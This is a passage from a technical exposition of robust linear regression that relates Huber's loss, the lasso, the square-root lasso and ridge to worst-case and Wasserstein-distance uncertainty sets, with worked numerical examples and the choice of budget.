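Huber's loss also arises without any probability model. Suppose the statistician may subtract a suspected error o from a residual r, but pays 2k for each unit of correction. The cheapest choice costs

minimum over o of (r − o)² + 2k|o|.

The first small correction lowers the squared residual at a rate of 2|r| and adds a penalty of 2k per unit. If |r| is at most k, no correction lowers the sum of the squared residual and the penalty, which stays at r². If |r| is larger, the statistician corrects until a residual of size k remains, and the sum is k² + 2k(|r| − k) = 2k|r| − k². The minimised sum, as a function of r, is Huber's loss.

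Fitting a regression with this loss therefore means choosing coefficients and corrections together:

minimise over β and o: (1/n) Σᵢ [(yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ − oᵢ)² + 2k|oᵢ|].

When k is large, every correction is zero and the fit is least squares. As k tends to zero, the fit approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute residuals.

In the moment game the Huber function came from an adversary's maximisation, and here it comes from the statistician's minimisation. Duality explains why the results agree. The price 2k|o| equals the largest value of 2μo over |μ| ≤ k. Substitute this and exchange the minimum and the maximum, which is allowed because the expression is convex in o and linear in μ. For fixed μ the best correction is o = r − μ, and what remains is

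L(r) = maximum over |μ| ≤ k of 2rμ − μ².

The formula is the same as in the adversary's problem from the previous section, with 2r in place of the linear score and k in place of ρ. In that problem μ was a mean response that could not exceed the cap, whereas here it is the part of the residual that the statistician chooses to leave uncorrected.

The two uses nevertheless protect against different things. Huber's loss can also be written as

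r² − (|r| − k)₊²,

which subtracts the squared overshoot of the residual. The moment game subtracted the squared overshoot of the prediction and left each response with its full influence on the fit.

### One wrong response

If four samples have features −3, −1, 1 and 3, and each response equals its feature, the correct slope is 1. Mistakenly recording the last response as 43 instead of 3 raises the cross-moment from 5 to 35 and the least-squares slope from 1 to 7.

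With Huber's loss, the fitted slope is 1 + b, where b makes the sum of xᵢψ(rᵢ) zero. The three correct samples contribute −11b and the corrupted one contributes 3k, so b = 3k/11. With k = 1 the slope is about 1.27. The statistician subtracts 38.2 from the last response, and the remaining residual of 1 still tilts the line. A smaller k reduces the tilt in proportion. At k = 22 the correction reaches zero and the slope is 7, as in least squares.

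| Rule | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 | Prediction at x = 1 if the last response is 403 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 7 | 21 | 61 |
| Lasso, ε = 0.4 | 6.92 | 20.76 | 60.92 |
| Predictions capped at ρ = 20, ε = 0.4 | 9.2 | 20 | no solution |
| Huber's loss, k = 1 | 1.27 | 3.82 | 1.27 |
| Huber's loss, k = 1, with lasso penalty, ε = 0.4 | 1.13 | 3.38 | 1.13 |

Capping the predictions makes the error at x = 1 worse. The wrong response still counts in full towards the cross-moment, and the rule's predictions must still give a cross-moment of at least 34.6. With predictions of 20 and −20, the outer points contribute only 30, so the inner points must contribute the rest. If the last response is 403, no rule within the cap can reach the required cross-moment.

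Giving the lasso a larger budget doesn't solve the problem either. With ε = 30 the lasso returns the correct slope, but only because the error moved the cross-moment away from zero by exactly 30. If the last response were −37, an error of the same size in the other direction, the cross-moment would be −25 and the same lasso would return zero, as it would on the correct data. Huber's loss with k = 1 gives a slope of 0.73 in the first case and 1 in the second.

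### Before the decision or after it

Blanchet and colleagues explain the contrast by the order of events. In distributionally robust optimisation the sample is sound, the statistician commits to a rule, and the environment then shifts. The statistician therefore minimises a maximum. In robust statistics the contamination comes first. The statistician sees its result and wants a rule for the clean distribution behind it, so there is room for optimism about what the clean data looked like. This suggests a double minimisation:

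minimise over β and over Q in ℛ: E_Q[(Y − βᵀX)²],

where ℛ, which they call the rectification set, contains distributions that the sample might have had before the contamination. Huber's loss fits this pattern, with a price on corrections instead of a fixed set.

The names make the difference easy to miss. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Huber coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that handle outliers.

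Other rectification sets lead to other classical estimators. Blanchet and colleagues report a result of Jiang and Xie, who let the statistician reweight the observations. If the weights ωᵢ must satisfy Σ 1/ωᵢ = n², the smallest value of Σ ωᵢ(yᵢ − θ)² is the square of the mean absolute deviation from θ, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The θ that minimises this value is therefore the median. The statistician gives small weights to observations far from θ, whereas a worst-case adversary would give them large ones.

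However, when the errors occurred does not by itself determine whether the statistician should be optimistic. The adversaries in earlier sections, who alter the data matrix, also represent errors that occurred before the fit, yet there the statistician prepared for the worst. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that the double minimisation lacks a justification of its own. Its supporters defend it by citing the respected estimators it reproduces rather than by deriving a guarantee.

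Chan and colleagues instead keep the worst case and ask which distributions belong in the uncertainty set. Suppose an adversary may move a fraction α of the true distribution's probability anywhere before the sample is drawn. If the statistician assumes nothing about the true distribution, the set must include distributions that place probability α on a single remote point, because that point could be genuine. The worst-case squared error is then infinite, as the previous section noted. Even with a bounded loss, the worst case gives extra weight to the samples that fit worst, whereas Huber's loss reduces their weight.

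Assuming a shape for the true distribution changes this. If the distribution is normal with variance one and an unknown mean, the confidence set needs to contain only the means for which a contaminated normal distribution could plausibly have produced the sample. Chan and colleagues prove that any confidence set that has the same guarantee and varies continuously with the data must contain theirs. For a family of symmetric distributions that includes the normal, their set is never wider than a confidence interval built on Huber's estimator, and for some data the two are equally wide.

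The drawback is that computation is harder, since the set need not be convex. In one of their examples, 70 per cent of the data lie around 0 and 30 per cent around 5, and α is 0.3. With a generous allowance for sampling error, the set consists of two separate intervals, one for each group, because the smaller group could be the genuine one. Their comparison with Huber also concerns the centre of a single variable and does not yet extend to regression. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) gives polynomial-time algorithms for the combined problem of worst-case fitting when the training data contain outliers.

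### Huber's loss with a lasso penalty

In linear regression the two kinds of protection combine easily. Let the statistician correct the responses at the price 2k, and then face the moment adversary, who may shift each cross-moment of the corrected data by at most ε. If the cap on E[Y²] is the mean square of the corrected responses, the statistician minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ [(yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ − oᵢ)² + 2k|oᵢ|] + 2ε‖β‖₁

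over β and o, which is Huber's loss with a lasso penalty. The statistician is optimistic about past errors and pessimistic about future shifts. In the example the slope is 1.13, against 0.92 for the lasso on the correct data.

The problem is also a lasso with one additional feature per sample, whose coefficient is that sample's correction. This makes it easy to compute, but for years the best error bounds were disappointing. Suppose the true rule uses s of the d features, the noise has standard deviation σ, and an adversary may replace a fraction α of the responses with any values. Measure the error by the root mean squared difference between the fitted and the true rule on new cases. Earlier work bounded it by about σ√(s log d/n) + σ√α. Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, improved this to

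σ√(s log d/n) + σα,

up to logarithmic factors, for normally distributed features. With 1 per cent outliers, the last term falls from 0.1σ to 0.01σ, constants aside. The outliers do not slow the rate at all as long as they number at most about √(sn), which is 500 for n = 10,000 and s = 25.

The older proofs bounded the errors in the coefficients and the corrections together. Dalalyan and Thompson noticed that only the coefficients need to be accurate. Errors in the corrections affect the coefficients only to the extent that a combination of features resembles a correction to a few samples. This rarely happens with normally distributed features, because their combinations are spread over all samples. If each feature were non-zero in only one sample, we could not distinguish a coefficient from a correction.

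The theorem gives little practical guidance on k. Its threshold grows with √(log n) and is about nine noise standard deviations for 1,000 samples, far above Huber's 1.40. Dalalyan and Thompson call some of the constants too large for practical use. In their simulations with 1,000 samples and 100 features, the error grew roughly in proportion to the fraction of outliers, as predicted, when outliers made up as much as a quarter of the responses.

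Sasai and Fujisawa (2020), in *Robust estimation with Lasso when outputs are adversarially contaminated*, give what they call "a correct proof" of the faster rate, based on the point where Huber's loss turns from quadratic to linear. In practice, both k and the penalty weight should scale with the noise, which outliers make hard to measure. Sasai and Fujisawa (2025), in *An Easily Tunable Approach to Robust and Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, therefore alternate between fitting the coefficients and re-estimating the average absolute noise. They estimate this average by splitting the absolute residuals into blocks and taking the median of the block averages, which a few outliers cannot move far. Their bound for the coefficients also holds for heavy-tailed noise with finite variance.

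### Can clean features help more?

The term σα does not shrink as the sample grows. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, show that it can shrink if the corrupted responses are selected at random, even when their corrupted values depend on the features. They assume normal features and no sparsity. With a single feature, they keep only the samples whose feature is large and minimise the absolute residuals. An error in the response distorts the slope less when the feature is larger, and a bigger sample allows a stricter cut-off. This reverses the usual advice to discard extreme points, and it works only because the features are known to be correct.

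With many features, the method has to search over all directions, which is computationally infeasible. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, a broad class, cannot improve on σα with a feasible amount of computation. Huber's loss is therefore close to the best that fast methods of this kind can do. If the adversary can also choose which responses to corrupt, no method can remove the σα term.

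### Learning how a system moves

*Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes* (Kim and Lavaei, 2026) applies Huber's loss to a system observed over time. The features are functions of the system's current state, and the responses are the coordinates of its next state. Ordinary noise may disturb the system at every step, or an attacker may push it at random times, with probability below one half at each step. An attack changes the system's actual state, so the resulting state is a corrupted response for one step but a correct feature for the next.

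The analyst may not know which kind of disturbance to expect. Least squares suits independent noise with mean zero, where its error falls as 1/√T over T steps, but attacks in a consistent direction bias it. Minimising absolute residuals recovers the system exactly under occasional attacks with no other noise. Kim and Lavaei prove that Huber's loss achieves the 1/√T rate under independent mean-zero noise, if the noise is symmetric or the features are linear in the state, and has an error of order k under the attacks. The error in the four-sample example, 3k/11, is also of order k.

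They recommend the smallest k for which a fixed share of the noise falls between −k/2 and k/2. In their simulation, attacks hit 40 per cent of the steps. Minimising absolute error recovered the system exactly after about 100 steps, while Huber's loss left a small constant error but did much better than least squares.

### When the features are corrupted

Huber's loss gives little protection against wrong features. In the example, if the last response is 3 again but its feature is recorded as 43, the slope with k = 1 is 0.07. The loss caps each residual, but a sample's pull on the slope is its capped residual times its feature. This pull can reach 43k for the corrupted sample but at most 5k for the other three combined. The line therefore passes close to the corrupted sample, whose residual of −0.11 is too small to reveal the error.

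Removing samples with extreme features before the fit helps somewhat. Dalalyan and Thompson sketch a bound for this approach in which outliers leave the rate unchanged only if there are at most about (sn)^(1/3) of them. For n = 10,000 and s = 25 that is 63, compared with 500 when only responses are wrong. They also cite Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, who showed in 2013 that no convex loss with a convex penalty can reliably identify the relevant features if an adversary may corrupt whole samples. Chen and colleagues instead replaced the inner products in the lasso with trimmed versions.

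Later methods reach an error of order σα even when both features and responses are corrupted, at least for normally distributed features. With sparse coefficients, they need more data than the lasso does on clean data. *RobustLDS* (2026) cites a polynomial-time method whose sample size grows as s² log d/α², while the lasso's grows in proportion to s.

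## Adversaries limited by the average size of their changes

Huber's loss corrects errors that have already happened, mainly in the responses. An analyst who expects the features of future cases to differ from the recorded ones again needs a worst-case adversary. Earlier sections gave this adversary a budget for the whole data matrix, for each column or for each sample. A Wasserstein budget limits only the average movement, so the adversary may move some samples much farther than others, and may split a sample and move its parts in different directions. If the parts must average to the original sample, the penalty changes from that of the square-root lasso to that of ridge.

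### Moving probability at a cost

Kuhn and colleagues compare two probability distributions to two piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand to carry from each point of the first pile to each point of the second. The p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p = min over plans of (E[‖Z − Ẑ‖^p])^(1/p),

where Ẑ is the starting point of a randomly chosen grain and Z is its destination. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within distance δ of the empirical one.

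In regression, let D be the change to the features of a randomly drawn case. Blanchet and colleagues make it infinitely costly to change a response, so only the features move, and the adversary may choose any D with

E[‖D‖^p] ≤ δ^p.

The average runs over the samples, and over the parts of any sample the adversary splits. A larger p makes long moves count more toward the average, relative to short ones. For p = ∞, no part of any sample may move further than δ.

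### The square-root lasso from an average budget

Write MSE for the mean squared error (1/n)‖y − Xβ‖₂² on the recorded data. With p = 2, the worst-case mean squared error for fixed β is

(√MSE + δ‖β‖_*)²,

where ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that measures movement. To prove this, let r be the residual of a randomly drawn case. The adversary changes it to r − βᵀD. The triangle inequality holds for root mean squares too, so

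√E[(r − βᵀD)²] ≤ √E[r²] + √E[(βᵀD)²] ≤ √MSE + δ‖β‖_*.

The second step uses |βᵀD| ≤ ‖β‖_*‖D‖. The adversary reaches the bound by moving sample i by

dᵢ = −δ(rᵢ/√MSE)v,

where v has norm one and vᵀβ = ‖β‖_*. The mean squared length of these moves is δ², and they multiply every residual by the same factor, 1 + δ‖β‖_*/√MSE. (If all residuals are zero, the adversary moves every sample by δv.)

Minimising the square is the same as minimising its root, so if the length of a move is the largest change to any feature, the safest rule is the square-root lasso with weight δ. The column adversary of Xu and colleagues leads to the same fit when c = √n δ. In the four-sample example, δ = 0.5 corresponds to c = 1, and the fit is again (2.709, 0). Its root mean squared error is 2.58 on the recorded data and 3.94 in the worst case. The adversary moves the features of the first sample by 0.83 but those of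 the fourth by only 0.06, because the rule predicts the fourth response almost exactly.

The column adversary and the Wasserstein adversary have the same best attack, although each has an option the other lacks. The column adversary can use its full budget for the first feature on one sample and its full budget for the second feature on another, which would exceed the average budget because both samples' changes count towards it. The Wasserstein adversary can split samples. Neither option increases the worst-case squared error.

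Blanchet and colleagues also consider an adversary who can change both the features and the responses, with changes to either counted equally. The penalty is then δ times the dual norm of (β, −1). With Euclidean distance, this is δ√(‖β‖₂² + 1), which has the same form as El Ghaoui and Lebret's penalty. If distance is instead the largest change in any feature or response, the penalty is δ(‖β‖₁ + 1), and the added constant δ does not affect the fit.

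### Why the budget must limit squared distances

The proof by Blanchet and colleagues takes a different route, through a charge on movement. Suppose the adversary pays γ for each unit of squared distance. Sample i then contributes

max over t ≥ 0 of (|rᵢ| + t‖β‖_*)² − γt²,

and the worst case under the budget is the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of γδ² plus the average contribution. If γ exceeds ‖β‖_*², the contribution is rᵢ²γ/(γ − ‖β‖_*²), and minimising over γ gives the formula above. The best γ measures how much damage a larger budget would do. At the robust fit in the example it is about 21.3, so raising δ² from 0.25 to 0.26 would raise the worst-case mean squared error by about 0.21.

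If p is below 2, the penalty for moving a distance t grows as t^p, while the squared error grows as t². However heavily movement is penalised, the adversary gains by moving far enough, so the worst-case error is infinite for every β except zero. The adversary needs to move only a tiny part of a sample. For example, suppose p = 1, δ = 0.5 and the least-squares coefficients are (4, 1). If the adversary moves one millionth of the probability a distance of 500,000, the average movement is 0.5, but the expected squared error exceeds six million. Moving a smaller part further, with the same average movement, increases the error even more.

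Squared loss needs a cap on the mean squared distance, which the budget provides when p = 2 but a limit on the average distance does not. The moment game needed its cap on E[Y²] for a similar reason. Losses that grow only linearly do not need such a cap, so Chen and Paschalidis could limit just the average distance for absolute error and logistic regression. Blanchet and colleagues prove that with p = 1 the penalty δ‖β‖_* also results for the support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero for confident correct predictions and linear otherwise.

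### One budget shared among the samples

The square-root lasso corresponds to p = 2 and adversarial training, with its separate budget for each sample, to p = ∞. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro connect them in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. They prove that for every p from 2 to ∞ the worst-case mean squared error is

max (1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖_*)² over all tᵢ ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ^p ≤ δ^p.

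(For p = ∞, no tᵢ may exceed δ.) This is adversarial training in which the adversary chooses how to divide a shared budget among the samples. Some earlier work had proved only that the expression is a lower bound.

The formula moves each sample as a whole, although the adversary could split it. To see why splitting does not help, suppose the adversary spends ν = t^p on sample i. The squared residual becomes

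rᵢ² + 2|rᵢ|‖β‖_*ν^(1/p) + ‖β‖_*²ν^(2/p).

For p ≥ 2, neither exponent exceeds one, so each additional unit of the adversary's budget increases the error by no more than the previous unit did. The adversary therefore loses nothing by moving all parts of a sample equally far. For p < 2, the last exponent exceeds one, so the adversary can increase the error without limit by concentrating its budget on an ever smaller part of the sample.

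The next table shows how the adversary divides its budget against the rule (3, 0) in the four-sample example. The residuals are 4, −2, −2 and 0, δ is 0.5, and movement means the largest change to any feature.

| p | Move, residual 4 | Move, each residual −2 | Move, residual 0 | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0 | 15.60 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 14.61 |
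| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 14.25 |

With p = 2, the moves are proportional to the residuals, and the adversary leaves the perfectly predicted sample alone. With p = 4, long moves use up so much more of the budget than short ones that the adversary spreads it more evenly. The worst-case error falls as p rises because the uncertainty set shrinks.

When there are more features than samples, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator for every budget up to some threshold, as described earlier. Stefansson and colleagues prove that this threshold is the same for every p above 2, but typically higher for p = 2. At an exact fit, all residuals are zero. If p > 2, the adversary then does the most damage by moving all samples equally far, so it can enlarge a small new residual in one sample using only that sample's share of the budget. If p = 2, every division of the budget does equal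 damage, so the adversary can spend all of it on the sample with the new residual. Small errors therefore raise the worst-case loss more when p = 2, and the exact fit remains optimal up to a larger budget. In the earlier example with features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) and responses 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for p > 2 and 0.71 for p = 2.

In other respects p seems to matter less. As the sample grows, Stefansson and colleagues' bounds on prediction error at the recorded features shrink at the same rate for every p, and their simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ are consistent with this.

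### Changes that average to zero

All these attacks move the features of each sample in the direction that enlarges its residual. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, consider an adversary who can't do this systematically. It has the budget E[‖D‖²] ≤ δ², but its changes must also average to zero at each sample:

E[D | sample i] = 0 for every i.

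To change a sample at all, the adversary must split it into parts that balance around the original features. The expected squared error is

E[(r − βᵀD)²] = E[r²] − 2E[rβᵀD] + E[(βᵀD)²].

The residual r is a fixed number once we know the sample, so at sample i the middle term averages to rᵢβᵀE[D | sample i], which is zero. What remains is at most

MSE + δ²‖β‖_*².

The adversary reaches this by moving half of each sample by δv and the other half by −δv, where v is the vector from the earlier attack. With Euclidean distance, the penalty is δ²‖β‖₂², so the safest rule is exactly the ridge fit with λ = δ². Since λ does not depend on the responses, no conversion is needed.

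In the four-sample example, if the total variance of the changes is limited to 0.6, ridge divides (4, 1) by 1.6. This gives the fit (2.5, 0.625), whose worst-case mean squared error is about 10.4. If the adversary had the same budget but could also shift the average position of each sample, the error of this fit could reach 20.5, and the safest fit would be about (1.62, 0.41).

Under the mean-zero condition, the adversary can change only one of the three moments that determine the squared error. The matrix E[XXᵀ] grows by the covariance matrix S of the changes, which adds βᵀSβ to the error, while E[Y²] and the cross-moments stay the same. In the cross-moment game, the adversary held E[XXᵀ] fixed and shifted the cross-moments, so the added error was linear in the size of β rather than quadratic. The Wasserstein adversary without the mean-zero condition can change both E[XXᵀ] and the cross-moments,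 and squaring √MSE + δ‖β‖_* gives one term linear in ‖β‖_* and one quadratic.

Li and colleagues let the adversary change some features more easily than others, and those features then receive a heavier ridge penalty. For logistic regression they obtain only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, the ordinary loss plus δ²‖β‖₂²/8, because the curvature of the logistic loss varies and is at most 1/4.

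### Adversarial changes and random noise

Christopher Bishop had already shown in 1995 that adding a little random noise to a neural network's inputs during training has approximately the same effect as a Tikhonov penalty. For a linear rule the equivalence is exact, because independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² in every feature has covariance matrix S = σ²I and so adds the ridge penalty σ²‖β‖₂² to the expected squared error.

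Ridge with λ = 1/4 is therefore the best rule for the noise of variance 1/4 in an earlier section, where least squares did slightly better than the column-robust fit. It gives the coefficients (3.2, 0.8) and lowers the root of the expected squared residual norm to 5.44, from 5.74 for least squares.

Bishop averages over one known kind of noise, whereas Li and colleagues bound the damage from every mean-zero change within the budget, including changes that differ between samples or are correlated across features. Their adversary also needs less total variance to do the same damage. Independent noise with variance σ² in each of d features has a total variance of dσ², but only the component along β affects the predictions. The adversary puts all its variance into that component, so it needs a total of only σ².

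The mean-zero condition does not suit every kind of error. Blanchet and colleagues note in their 2024 review that, by a theorem of Strassen, the condition allows only changes that make the distribution more dispersed. This is reasonable if the features of future cases will scatter around the recorded values. But if an instrument has added independent noise to the true features, the recorded features are already more dispersed than the true ones, and no mean-zero change can restore the true distribution.

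### Between ridge and the square-root lasso

Li and colleagues also relax the condition. Suppose the average change at each sample may have length up to τ, and distance is Euclidean. Let sᵢ be the length of the average change at sample i. The adversary points these average changes in the most damaging direction and spends the rest of its budget on balanced changes along the same line. The worst-case mean squared error is

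MSE + δ²‖β‖₂² + 2‖β‖₂ · max (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ|rᵢ|,

where the maximum is over 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ τ with (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ² ≤ δ². With τ = 0 the last term vanishes, which leaves ridge. For τ up to δ, every sᵢ equals τ, and the last term is 2τ‖β‖₂ times the mean absolute residual. At τ = δ the whole expression is the objective of adversarial training with Euclidean changes. Once τ reaches √n δ, the limit no longer matters, and the result is (√MSE + δ‖β‖₂)². For the rule (3, 0) in the example with δ = 0.5, the worst-case error rises from 8.25 at τ = 0 to 14.25 at τ = 0.5 and 15.60 at τ = 1.

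In tests on three public data sets, Li and colleagues shifted the features of the test cases to increase the error. Their relaxed method predicted better than least squares and ridge when the shifts were large. But they used the same δ² for ridge as for their own method, so ridge was trained against a weaker adversary. A larger ridge weight might have narrowed the gap.

The paper also reports image classification tests with neural networks, in which the relaxed method was right on 85.5 per cent of unaltered images, compared with 84.0 per cent for training without a limit on the average changes. Under the strongest attack reported, the figures were 80.9 and 80.7 per cent, while accuracy with ordinary training fell to 70.2 per cent. The limit therefore slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images without reducing robustness.

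### A variance limit on each feature

The mean-zero argument also works with a separate limit for each feature. Let the changes average to zero at each sample, and let the variance of the change to each feature be at most σ². By the triangle inequality for root mean squares,

√E[(Σⱼ βⱼDⱼ)²] ≤ Σⱼ |βⱼ|√E[Dⱼ²] ≤ σ‖β‖₁.

The adversary reaches the bound by tossing one coin for all the features. On heads it adds σ to every feature with a positive coefficient and subtracts σ from every feature with a negative one, and on tails it does the reverse. The worst-case mean squared error is therefore

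MSE + σ²‖β‖₁²,

with the square of the lasso penalty.

With σ² = 0.6 in the example, the safest rule is (2.5, 0). The second coefficient stays at zero because raising it would reduce the mean squared error at a rate of 2 per unit but increase the penalty at a rate of 2 × 0.6 × 2.5 = 3. This is also the lasso fit with λ = 2σ²‖β̂‖₁ = 3. Unlike the lasso penalty, the squared penalty never sets every coefficient to zero if some feature is correlated with the response, because it is almost flat near β = 0.

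Independent noise with the same variance of 0.6 in each feature would give the ridge fit (2.5, 0.625). The coefficient of X₂ is zero only because the adversary can coordinate its changes. When the first feature has a large coefficient, changes to the second that always push the prediction in the same direction as changes to the first add to the existing error. Independent changes partly cancel, so a small coefficient on X₂ adds almost no error.

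### Sets defined by means and covariances

For linear rules, an adversary with a Wasserstein budget and p = 2 is equivalent to one who may choose any distribution whose mean and covariance matrix are close enough to those of the data. The measure of closeness is the Gelbrich distance G, which Kuhn and colleagues define for two pairs of mean vector and covariance matrix by

G² = ‖μ − μ̂‖₂² + tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^(1/2)ΣΣ̂^(1/2))^(1/2)),

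where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a single variable with standard deviations σ and σ̂, this is just (μ − μ̂)² + (σ − σ̂)². Between two normal distributions, G equals the 2-Wasserstein distance with Euclidean cost.

Gelbrich proved in 1990 that, for other distributions, G is never larger than the Wasserstein distance. Every distribution in the Wasserstein set therefore also belongs to the moment set with the same δ, so the worst case over the moment set is at least as bad as the worst case over the Wasserstein set.

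For squared error it is no worse. Kuhn and colleagues show that G² is the smallest value of

‖μ − μ̂‖₂² + tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2C)

over all matrices C that could be the covariance between a case after the move and the same case before it. Given the best C, the adversary can replace each case ẑ by

μ + CΣ̂⁻¹(ẑ − μ̂) + noise,

where the noise is independent of ẑ, has mean zero and brings the covariance matrix up to Σ. (If Σ̂ has no inverse, a generalised inverse takes its place.) The mean squared movement is then exactly G². So for any mean and covariance matrix in the moment set, some distribution in the Wasserstein set has them too. The squared error of a linear rule depends on nothing else, and the two worst cases are equal. If features and responses can both move, both are (√MSE + δ√(‖β‖₂² + 1))². The same construction works when the responses must stay as recorded, if closeness then means the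 least mean squared movement of the features that produces the new moments.

Moment sets do contain distributions far from the data, as objected earlier, but this equality shows that this is not a problem for squared error. For example, a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean (0) and variance (1) as one that is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 10 or −10 with equal probability. G between them is therefore zero, but their 2-Wasserstein distance is about 1.34. With a budget of zero, a Wasserstein set contains only the empirical distribution, while the moment set contains every distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix. Blanchet and colleagues, who raise the objection in their review, make an exception for problems whose best solution depends only on means and variances.

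The objection applies again with other losses. The rule (3, 0) has a mean absolute error of 2 on the four samples, and the Wasserstein adversary cannot change this with a budget of zero. An adversary who only has to preserve the mean and covariance matrix can raise the error to 2.45 by making every residual either 2.45 or −2.45.

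## Choosing the size of the adversary's budget

The derivations so far took the adversary's budget as given, but in practice the analyst has to choose it. A budget seems easier to choose than a penalty weight because it describes how far the data may differ from the cases the model will be used to predict. But the difference can come from having a finite sample, from measurement error, or from conditions that change after the fit, and each source needs its own budget. Most of the theory concerns finite samples.

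### Covering the sampling error in the cross-moments

Suppose the responses follow a true linear rule, Y = β*ᵀX + e, where the noise e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ and does not depend on the features. Scale every feature to have mean square one. The observed cross-moments are then

m = (1/n)XᵀXβ* + (1/n)Xᵀe.

The first term contains the cross-moments of a response with conditional mean β*ᵀx at the recorded features, and the second is sampling error. Therefore, when the cap ρ² is large enough, the adversary in the moment game can choose the true regression function if and only if every entry of (1/n)Xᵀe is at most ε in absolute value.

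Each entry is normal with standard deviation σ/√n. All d of them stay within ε with probability at least 1 − α if

ε = σΦ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d))/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. For large d this quantile grows like √(2 log d), so ε is of order σ√(log d/n). With σ = 1, 10,000 samples, 1,000 features and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.041. A million features would raise it only to about 0.055.

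Once the uncertainty set contains the true regression function, the game also limits the error of the lasso fit β̂. Let w* and ŵ be the cross-moments of responses with conditional means β*ᵀx and β̂ᵀx. Both lie within ε of m, so they differ by at most 2ε in any entry. The adversary chose β̂ᵀx because no permitted function has a smaller mean square. A small step from β̂ᵀx towards β*ᵀx therefore cannot lower the mean square, which means that the average of β̂ᵀX(β* − β̂)ᵀX is at least zero. Hence

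(1/n)‖X(β* − β̂)‖₂² ≤ β*ᵀ(w* − ŵ) ≤ 2ε‖β*‖₁.

Standard lasso theory leads to the same budget without an adversary. It requires a penalty weight λ of at least twice the largest entry of (1/n)Xᵀe, so that the penalty outweighs any gain from fitting the noise. Since λ = 2ε in the moment game, the two requirements are identical. The robust derivation reinterprets the usual rate without changing its value, and the formula still contains σ, which the analyst rarely knows.

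### A bound that favours large budgets

Farnia and Tse take ε as given in their generalisation bound, which, as mentioned earlier, compares the learned rule with the best one for an uncertainty set centred on the true distribution. The theorem assumes independent samples, features of length at most B, responses between −L and L, and the cap ρ² at every feature value. With a Euclidean budget, the learned rule's worst-case error is higher by at most

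(8BLρ²/(ε√n)) · (1 + √(log(2/α)/2))

with probability at least 1 − α. For the lasso, B limits the largest feature instead of the length of the feature vector, and the bound gains a term of order √(log d).

A larger ε lowers the bound because it confines the coefficients to a smaller set. Setting them all to zero gives an objective value of at most ρ², so the best fit must satisfy 2ε‖β̂‖_* ≤ ρ². With fewer rules to choose from, the sample average is a more reliable guide to the expected loss of each.

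This result does not work well with a budget set for sampling error. If ε shrinks as 1/√n, the product ε√n stays constant and the bound stops falling. With B = L = ρ = 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 18.9/(ε√n). Always predicting zero exceeds the best worst-case error by at most 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With 10,000 samples, the bound is therefore useful only if ε exceeds 0.19, but the typical sampling error in the vector of cross-moments is at most 0.01. Smaller budgets may still do well, because the theorem gives only an upper limit. The lasso argument above works with a much smaller ε, but it assumes a linear relationship, which the theorem does not.

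### Tuning without the noise level

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang proposed the square-root lasso in 2011 so that analysts could set the penalty without knowing σ. At the lasso's minimum, the average product of each feature and the residual is at most λ/2, so λ has to double when the noise does. For the square-root lasso, the limit is δ times the root mean squared residual, which doubles along with the noise. The δ needed to cover the sampling error is the largest entry of (1/n)Xᵀe divided by the root mean square of e. This ratio depends on the shape of the noise distribution but not on σ, which is why statisticians call the method pivotal.

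Adversarial training is pivotal for a similar reason, since its penalty contains the mean absolute residual, which also doubles with the noise. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* extends the result to Wasserstein budgets for every p from 2 to ∞. The condition on the budget is

δ > 2‖(1/n)Xᵀe‖/s_q, where s_q = ((1/n)Σᵢ|eᵢ|^q)^(1/q) and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

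For p = 2, s_q is the root mean square of the noise, and for p = ∞ it is the mean absolute value. With normal noise, the mean absolute value is about 0.80 times the root mean square, so adversarial training needs a budget about 25 per cent larger than the square-root lasso.

The moment game is not pivotal when the analyst states ε as a fixed number, because the right choice of ε then depends on the noise level σ. Stating ε as a multiple of the root mean squared residual removes this dependence, but it also turns the lasso into the square-root lasso. With the multiple, the analyst doesn't have to estimate σ before choosing ε, though noise affects the accuracy of the fit in either case.

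### Slow and fast rates

When the budget meets the condition above, Stefansson and colleagues prove that the fitted and true predictions at the recorded features differ in mean square by at most

6δs_q‖β*‖_* + 2δ²‖β*‖_*².

If the noise is normal and no feature exceeds M in absolute value, the analyst can set the budget δ to KM√(log(d/γ)/n). If the analyst measures movement by the largest change to any feature, K can be any constant above 2√π (about 3.5). This budget is large enough with probability at least 1 − 4γ, and the error then falls as 1/√n. The features may be correlated in any way.

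A faster rate of 1/n needs further conditions. Movement must again mean the largest change to any feature, only s of the true coefficients may be non-zero, and the features must satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition requires a constant κ > 0, the same for all n, such that

‖Xv‖₂ ≥ κ√n‖v‖₂

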